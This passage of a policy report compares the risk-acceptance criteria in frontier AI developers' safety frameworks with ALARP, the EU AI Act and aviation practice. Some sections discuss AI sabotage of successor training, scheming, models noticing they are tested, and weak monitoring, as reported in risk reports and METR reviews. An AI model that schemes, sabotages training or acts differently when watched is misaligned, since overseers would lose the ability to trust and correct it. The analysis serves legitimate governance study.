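Several large developers published acceptance criteria in their own frameworks before the Code existed. Their capability thresholds have become quite detailed, but the final judgement on whether the safeguards are enough usually depends on a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" or "strong argument". None of the five frameworks below sets a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

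### Thresholds and tests at five companies

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. In self-improvement, a model can be Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

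OpenAI can go ahead only if it finds that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and approval is based on both, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the update, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because the parts on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Two teams could both call a risk sufficiently minimised even if one expected its filters to stop 90 percent of attackers and the other 99.9 percent. The first team's filters would let through a hundred times as many attackers.

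OpenAI has been cautious about the thresholds themselves and warned the public about one model without waiting for proof that it was Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert opinion and a few days of test results.

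Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds:

- The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.
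- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors.
- AI automates research in important fields, starting with AI research itself.

Only the fourth threshold has a numerical test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress happening in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year.

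In July, Anthropic clarified that only the overall pace of progress counts toward the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it at full speed, AI would be doubling the pace of research. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

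For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the first threshold, its plans include filters on dangerous questions, vetting of trusted users and security against model theft. Under the stricter industry recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aims to meet the recommendations but does not promise to if its competitors don't.

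For its own decisions, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the residual risk and explains whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. This resembles the weighing in the ALARP test, but HSE rules out risks above an upper limit whatever the benefits. Anthropic's policy has no such limit.

Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter as written. The company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It had also required a sixfold buffer between its current models and the next threshold, but dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise one. That same month, it disclosed that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026).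 The Code's safety margin avoids this problem because it does not require a specific number.

Both companies also have a second framework for legal requirements. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says it is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this criticism and the response from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the document was necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the gap matters because Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first inside AI companies.

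The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company recommends a level of security against theft and prepares a safety case like those in British military aviation. Before launching the model outside the company, it has to show in the safety case that it has reduced the risks to "manageable levels".

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If so, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development. If the model only gave significant help, the risk was high and Meta would hold back the release until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

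xAI is the exception in using a numerical acceptance criterion. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allowed release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a public test.

A limit on the share of restricted questions a model answers is easy to check, but it does not directly limit harm. The share answered also depends on which questions the testers choose. A model that answers 20 of 200 restricted questions has a rate of 10 percent and fails. If the testers add 250 crude questions and the model refuses them all, its rate falls to 4.4 percent (20 of 450) and it passes, although it is no safer.

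| Framework | What a threshold triggers | Test for going ahead | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release (High) or already during development (Critical) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | In thresholds only |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Filters, vetting, security, monitoring | Benefits justify the residual risk; a "strong argument" is recommended | In thresholds only |
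| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security level, safeguards, safety case | Risks at "manageable levels" | None for acceptance |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release (high) or a halt to development (critical) | Risk reduced to moderate | None for acceptance |
| xAI, August 2025 | Refusals and filters | Test scores within limits | Under 1 in 20 answers; dishonest under half the time |

### An assessment against 65 criteria

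Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

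Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, but found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. When a company doesn't state a tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders cannot easily work out what it is and cannot tell when the company loosens it.

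Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. It would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but nobody in the industry has yet written down a good way to decide how much risk is too much.

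A low score partly means that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain, because Stelling and colleagues work there and their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the assessment. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that written commitments may differ from practice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it 34 percent.

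The law may discourage companies from being more precise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A promise to make a strong argument is much harder to break than a promise to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, which would give a prosecutor something definite to test.

### When a rival is less careful

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. A developer can fix that baseline at a date. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI of 2023. When the baseline is fixed, a model's help counts in full even if competitors already offer the same help.

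Other clauses use a baseline that depends on what competitors have released. Under Meta's test, a model might no longer "uniquely enable" an attack once a rival had released an equally capable model. OpenAI may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

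Anthropic allows a similar argument. If it finds the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. The decision needs higher-level approval if the argument plays a major role (see "Who accepts residual risk at an AI developer"). Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models.

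There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model's help with an attack. A careless developer's safeguards let 10 percent of them through, and a careful developer's let 1 percent through. If all 1,000 go to the careless developer, 100 get help whatever the careful developer does. The careful developer's strict filters then mostly get in the way of legitimate researchers.

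Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument about pausing. It argues that if one company stopped to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The arithmetic is less favourable if the criminals try both models. Assuming that the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 10.9 percent of the criminals get help from at least one model:

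1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109

Now suppose the careful developer relaxes its safeguards so that they let 5 percent through. They are still twice as strict as its rival's, but 14.5 percent of the criminals now get help:

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

That is 145 people instead of 109, an increase of a third. OpenAI would have to decide whether such an increase was "meaningful", and it has not published a figure for what counts as meaningful.

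A moving baseline can do more damage over many releases. Suppose all the AI models on the market together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Every developer accepts a new model if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth, and every new model raises it by the full tenth.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
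| 10 | About 1 in 3,900 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | About 1 in 1,500 | 6.7 times |
| 40 | About 1 in 220 | 45 times |

Five developers that each released four models a year would reach the last row in two years, and each could truthfully report that no release had raised the risk by more than 10 percent. A fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 would have stopped the 25th release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

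Anthropic tries to limit this danger by promising to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic had five close competitors and just one was careless, neither promise would apply. That may well be the usual situation in a crowded market, and it is also where the marginal-risk argument is most tempting. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's reply to Calvin listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the costly things the company had done for safety.

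The collective-action problem is real, but any developer can use it as an excuse to proceed, and if all of them do, nobody stops. An airline cannot excuse skipped inspections by pointing to a rival that also skips them, because the regulator holds both to the same rule. Anthropic similarly expects that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations for AI is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

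### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before rewriting its policy. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the old policy required a written case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

1. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".
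2. It therefore did not rely on that finding alone. It had already promised to write a report on possible sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.
3. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. It found the evidence clearly presented but criticised the report's rigour and its handling of the possibility that the model had noticed it was being tested. By 3 March, Anthropic had sent METR a revised report.
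4. Under its new policy, Anthropic also covered the model in its first Risk Report. There it argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was "very low".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not accept the reasoning behind step 4 and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had already released the model by then and had not needed METR's agreement to do so, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's certificate before putting an aircraft on the market.

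Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July in 186 pages. Its discussion of misalignment focuses mainly on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. The report bases its argument on separate claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It also claims that if such unknown misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

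The risk left by these claims depends on what probabilities the words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1 percent chance of hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would work 70 percent of the time. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then at most 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. If the words mean 5 percent and 55 percent, the upper limit is 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25 percent. An aviation regulator would consider either figure enormous for an accident with thousands of deaths.

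Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk of chemical and biological misuse, after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters that guard against it. During those months, the company had accepted a larger residual risk than it knew. An airline would have the same problem if it relied on an inspection that its mechanics were not carrying out.

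Anthropic's report also covers lapses in the company's own work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. A separate part of the company's report sets out the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, which are weighed against the risks. Anthropic is assessing these benefits itself, and it earns its revenue by going ahead.

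### METR's verdict on the August report

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

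This makes the conclusion less reassuring for later models. If a model is safe mostly because it cannot do much damage, a more capable successor may be dangerous even if the developer changes nothing else. Anthropic says in its policy that it expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on limited capabilities, and later ones to rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. METR found weaknesses in the evidence needed for those later arguments. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave the reviewers the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

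They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. That doubt makes a "low" rating much less informative. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and suppose Anthropic's methods would rate a low risk as "low" 95 percent of the time. The table shows how much a "low" rating should reassure that reader.

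| Chance of a "low" rating if the risk is actually high | Reader's suspicion after seeing "low" |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 80 percent | 8.6 percent |

In the second row, the report barely changes the reader's mind, even though its conclusion may well be true.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and kept their conclusions.

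METR had much more access for its second review, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. The developer and a well-informed reviewer could not settle whether a model had passed a capability threshold, even though such a threshold is supposed to give a clearer answer than an estimate of likelihood.

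Readers cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together.

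## Whether AI developers must reduce risk below the acceptance line

Suppose a developer has judged the biological risk from its new model acceptable, and an engineer then proposes another filter that would cost £200,000 a year and stop half the attackers who get past the existing safeguards. Under the ALARP test, the developer would have to buy the filter unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Under a capability threshold, the developer needs no further safeguards until a model reaches the next tier, so it could turn the filter down without giving a reason.

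Aviation is divided on whether risk must be reduced below the acceptance line. British military projects must apply the ALARP test, while the FAA calls it desirable to reduce a medium risk further. EU law on AI contains several phrases that might oblige a developer to keep reducing risk below that line, but none clearly amounts to an ALARP requirement.

### What the Code asks once a risk is acceptable

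Article 55 of the AI Act tells providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how far. Under the Code of Practice, signatories commit to "appropriate" safety mitigations to ensure that the risks are acceptable. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating the risk. If that purpose is to make the risk acceptable, a filter that an engineer could add is unnecessary when the risk is already acceptable without it.

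Other parts of the Code suggest that a developer may have to reduce an acceptable risk further. In one recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code sets this standard above "best practice", meaning the methods that providers of such models accept as the best. A developer must also keep its framework state of the art and reassess it at least every 12 months after releasing a model. If the filter came from the forefront of research, the developer might therefore have to adopt it even though the model had already passed.

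Neither reading involves weighing a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes. The developer could refuse a £200 filter under the first reading and might have to buy a £200 million one under the second.

The recital on proportionality calls for mitigation to be proportionate to the risk, but the only consequence it gives concerns the degree of scrutiny, such as the level of detail in documents and reports. It doesn't call for weighing the cost of a mitigation against the risk it would remove. Another recital favours efficient methods that are at least as safe as the alternatives, and targeted ones that don't unduly reduce a model's usefulness in biomedicine. A developer could use that recital to choose the cheaper of two equally good filters, but not to decide whether to buy a filter at all.

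The Code comes closest to ALARP when it exempts developers from the cybersecurity commitment for any model less capable than one that anybody can download. Protecting such a model would cost money and remove hardly any risk, since a thief could download a more capable one for free.

### "As far as technically feasible"

The AI Act has a more explicit duty to keep reducing risk, but it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps run a power grid. The duty covers a frontier model only when the model is part of such a system.

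The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to bring the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 in 100 qualified applicants, and the provider considers this acceptable. If a redesign could reduce the errors to 1 in 100, the second requirement would seem to oblige the provider to make the change anyway.

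Taken alone, those words are stricter than ALARP, which lets an organisation omit a feasible safeguard if its cost is extreme. Two other paragraphs of Article 9 soften them. One limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and the other calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the drafting dispute that led to this mixture. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible", and wanted the remaining risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested covering only risks that providers could reasonably mitigate. The final article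 keeps the Council's limit and Parliament's "technically feasible", but drops "reasonably" from "reasonably judged".

Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to "as far as possible" because a developer can always add one more safeguard, and they cited the experience with medical devices. An international standard had treated the same phrase in European device law as similar to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so manufacturers were evidently still weighing costs out of inspectors' sight.

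In practice, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art safeguards as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this nearly circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. They add that for medical devices, "state of the art" means something like current good industry practice. The Commission's draft request for AI standards similarly does not require the use of research that is still experimental, but under the Code the term means the forefront of research. The maker of a hiring tool may therefore have to do less than a frontier developer to meet a requirement with the same wording.

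Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend a test of reasonableness, drawn from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. They give the example of speed limits. A limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. A biology filter that blocked vaccine researchers along with terrorists would similarly make an AI model less useful, even if the filter was cheap to run. Under this test, a developer whose system poses intolerable risks compared with its benefits cannot defend itself by showing that it reduced them as far as technically feasible.

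Some lawyers think the Act already requires ALARP. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 as requiring providers to reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. He argues that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as methods improve, so a bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once someone finds out how. This reading is sensible, but Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion. Its word "reasonably" could equally support an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under that test, a provider could refuse a safeguard that cost twice its expected benefit, whereas ALARP would probably require it.

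### A proposal to apply ALARP to frontier models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend applying the test to frontier AI. They work at the University of York and come from safety assurance, the field that produces safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. They criticise AI safety cases for resting mostly on tests done just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the evidence.

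Their procedure for weapons knowledge shows what continuous reduction might involve.

1. The developer finds that it cannot remove all dangerous material from the training data, because there is too much data to check.
2. It trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests.
3. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
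4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains or pay for more safeguards. This includes side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because people rated flattery highly.

Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations used the training in step 3 to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer whose limit was 1 percent could stop there, but under ALARP it would have to find out what reaching 0.1 percent would cost.

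The York researchers also address a problem peculiar to extreme risks. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no developer could justify releasing a model with that chance. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because it lets the risk owner go ahead once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

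This only works if the severity is finite. If extinction were infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability would be worth an infinite amount, and no cost could be disproportionate. A developer could instead value the lives of the 8 billion people now alive at £2 million each, or £16 quadrillion in total. With a disproportion factor of 10, removing a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction would justify spending up to £160 million a year. For a one-in-a-million chance, the limit would be £160 billion a year. Counting future generations would raise both figures. The developer would still need to know how much a precaution lowers the probability of extinction, and nobody can measure that probability with or without the precaution.

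### What the missing likelihood does to the sum

The same difficulty arises with smaller disasters. Suppose misuse of a model could kill 10,000 people, and a safeguard would eliminate the risk. The table uses £2 million per life, slightly below HSE's figure, and the rule-of-thumb factor of 10 for high risks to the public.

maximum yearly cost = 10,000 deaths × yearly probability × £2 million × 10

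| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Maximum yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | £200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £20 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | £2 billion |

A developer that accepted the figures in the first row could refuse a safeguard costing £1 million a year, while one that accepted those in the last row would have to spend more than many companies earn. Experts could easily disagree by this much, since even for ransomware, a far more familiar crime, the top of SaferAI's range for yearly damage is 200 times the bottom.

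The likelihood also determines whether ALARP is the right test. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 is 50 times HSE's limit for industrial accidents that could kill 50 or more people, so an operator would have to reduce the risk or stop, whatever the safeguard cost. The Code has no upper limit. A developer that adopted ALARP's weighing of cost against risk without a limit could use it to defend a risk that British regulators would not allow in a chemical plant.

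### Deciding without a likelihood

A developer can get some way by turning the formula round. Instead of estimating the probability first, it calculates how low the probability would have to be before the safeguard became grossly disproportionate:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (deaths × share of risk removed × value per life × factor)

The engineer's filter costs £200,000 and halves the risk. With the same 10,000 deaths at stake, the break-even probability is 200,000 / (10,000 × 0.5 × 2,000,000 × 10), or 1 in 500,000 a year. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of such an attack between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The whole range is above the break-even probability, so the developer should buy the filter even though the experts disagree by a factor of 1,000. For a safeguard that costs £100 million and also halves the risk, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is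 inside the experts' range, so the calculation does not settle whether the developer should buy it.

The burden of proof matters most in such unresolved cases. If it fell on the developer, as it does on British employers, the developer would have to buy the £100 million safeguard unless it could show that the chance of an attack was below 1 in 1,000. A shortage of data would then favour buying the safeguard. With a capability threshold, the developer can refuse either safeguard without discussing the probability.

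A developer needs even less information to compare safeguards. If one option costs £1 million and removes 40 percent of the risk, and another costs £5 million and removes 50 percent, the first removes more risk per pound, however likely the harm is. A developer could also check whether its decisions are consistent. If it has already paid £10 million to remove a tenth of the original risk, it would struggle to explain why it rejected a £2 million safeguard that would remove another fifth.

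This requires developers to measure how well safeguards work. Engineers in other industries use safety integrity levels, which grade a safeguard by how often it fails when needed. In Khlaaf and Myers West's table, a level 1 safeguard fails 1 to 10 percent of the time and a level 4 safeguard at most 0.01 percent. In Gray Swan's public tests, 2.8 percent of attempts to break models' safeguards succeeded, which would correspond to level 1. The comparison is rough, because an attacker who fails can try again. Neither the levels nor the cost comparison shows when to stop reducing risk, because that depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

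Developers could settle that question by following recognised good practice, without any arithmetic, as most British employers do. The Code already has something similar for security. Signatories have to encrypt stored copies of unreleased models, review who has access to them at least every six months, and check the backgrounds of staff who could obtain them. If they leave out a listed measure, they must achieve the same objective another way. For safety mitigations, such as filters and training a model to refuse, the Code only gives examples. The difference is probably because companies have more experience securing computers than preventing chatbots from giving terrorists dangerous biological knowledge.

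### Objections to importing ALARP

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards for deriving safety requirements, and call this among the most significant challenges for safety cases. The Code's definition of best practice doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on what the providers themselves accept. If a handful of AI companies all left out an expensive safeguard, omitting it could become accepted practice. HSE, by contrast, consults trade unions and others before it recognises a practice as good.

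A general-purpose model is also awkward to assess. Khlaaf and Myers West treat ALARP as part of the traditional meaning of safety, but insist that engineers can only assess a system for a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a specific type of aircraft against requirements for that type, and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. A filter might be a reasonable burden on students but an unreasonable one on a virology laboratory using the same model. Developers could partly address this by running a separate ALARP test for each version they offer, such as a public version and a version for vetted scientists.

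Another objection concerns who bears the harm. The miners for whom British courts developed the test earned wages from the mine, and airline passengers choose to fly, but someone who dies in an AI-assisted epidemic may never have used the model or known it existed. An AI rule would need a limit on total harm, because the limits on individual risk that protect the public in Britain would be little help. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 80 million each, far below the 1 in 1 million that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

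Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions, not developers, to set such a limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who favour reasonableness, largely agree. They doubt that technologists can legitimately make such value-laden judgements, and want regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say.

Competition may distort the calculation too. The British test counts time as well as money, so a developer might try to include the sales it would lose by launching three months late. For a leading model, those lost sales could far exceed the price of any filter. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar argument, in which the value of staying ahead in a supposed AI race with China is used to justify lower safety thresholds. Guidance on the medical-device standard, quoted by Fraser and Bello y Villarino, warns against using economic practicability "as a rationale for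 the acceptance of unnecessary risk". A regulator could apply that principle by excluding lost market share from the permitted costs, much as HSE refuses to consider whether an employer is short of money.

Excluding the effect of rivals' models would be harder. Suppose 80 percent of the attackers stopped by the engineer's filter would get the same help from a careless competitor. The filter would then prevent only a fifth as many deaths, and the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000. With several careless competitors, the break-even probability would rise further, and each competitor could make the same calculation about the others. A rule requiring every developer to use the filter would avoid this problem, because the regulator would compare the cost to the whole industry with all the deaths prevented.

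## Who may accept residual risk in aviation

In aviation, a manager decides whether to accept the risk that remains after an organisation has added its safeguards, and larger risks go to more senior managers. The FAA and the US military both set in advance which ranks may accept which risks, while airlines mostly decide this for themselves, within limits that regulators enforce. Seniority is little help if the manager misunderstands the risk, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

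### The FAA's three tiers

For an issue or change that affects more than one of its main offices, the FAA names the people who may accept the risk.

| Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | An associate or assistant administrator, or the chief operating officer of the Air Traffic Organization |
| Medium | The managers in the affected offices who have responsibility for the issue and authority over it |
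| Low | Whoever each office's own rules specify |

The FAA wants the decision made at the lowest level where a manager has both responsibility and authority. A manager who cannot stop an operation or pay for a safeguard has no real choice about the risk. The table assigns the decision according to the initial risk, before any new safeguards. Read literally, this means an associate administrator must decide on a hazard initially rated high, even if analysts expect a safeguard to reduce it to medium.

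The analysts who estimate a risk are not allowed to accept it, which gives them less reason to distort an estimate to avoid an awkward decision. Approving a safeguard is also separate from accepting the risk, and different managers may make the two decisions. In the landing-gear case, one manager might agree to issue an inspection rule while another accepts the chance that inspectors will miss a crack. Under the order, no manager has to accept a risk. According to the FAA's 2024 guidance, offices that disagree can take the dispute to the agency's safety committee and then to its executive council.

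### Accepting a risk by doing nothing

The FAA needs a manager's signature to start a planned change, but it can count an existing risk as accepted without one. The rules differ because withholding a signature prevents a new risk but doesn't remove an existing one. For example, if no manager signs for a new flight procedure, the old one stays in force and nobody faces the new risk, but aircraft with cracked landing gear keep flying whether or not a manager signs.

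The FAA acknowledges that it often has to tolerate a higher risk in an existing operation than it would allow in a new one, because fixes take time. Each office must have procedures for managing high risks in the meantime. In air traffic control, the chief operating officer must either approve the interim measures and accept the risk, or stop the operation.

Smoke in the 737 MAX is a recent example. Its engines have a device that reduces vibration after severe damage, such as a bird strike, but the device can let oil into the aircraft's air supply. This happened on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, and on the second the captain could barely see past the first officer. Both aircraft landed safely.

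FAA accident investigators proposed an emergency directive requiring different take-off procedures until a permanent fix was ready. In November 2024, the agency's Corrective Action Review Board chose a software fix without the interim procedures, FOD News reports. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, opponents argued that the interim procedures could increase pilots' workload and create new dangers. US airlines were flying 612 of the affected MAX aircraft in May 2025, and installing the fix will take until mid-2028.

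By the FAA's definition, the agency has accepted the risk for the years in between. That may have been the right choice, since nobody had reported another case by January 2026. But government auditors found that the board had not addressed all the investigators' concerns.

### The US military needs the users' agreement

The US Department of Defense manages the safety of its equipment, including aircraft, under a standard called MIL-STD-882E. The standard has four risk levels and requires the appropriate official to accept a known risk before the equipment exposes anyone to it. A separate instruction, quoted in a briefing published by the defence-industry association NDIA (2015), sets the ranks of the officials who may accept risk.

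| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Air Force | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects | Yes |
| Medium or low | Program manager, who runs the project | No |

The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the equipment. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 “Accept risk and document”*, this representative must give "formal concurrence" before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. On paper, this is close to a veto, but the representative is usually a military command, which may want the equipment as much as the project office does. The FAA's table gives no such role to pilots or passengers.

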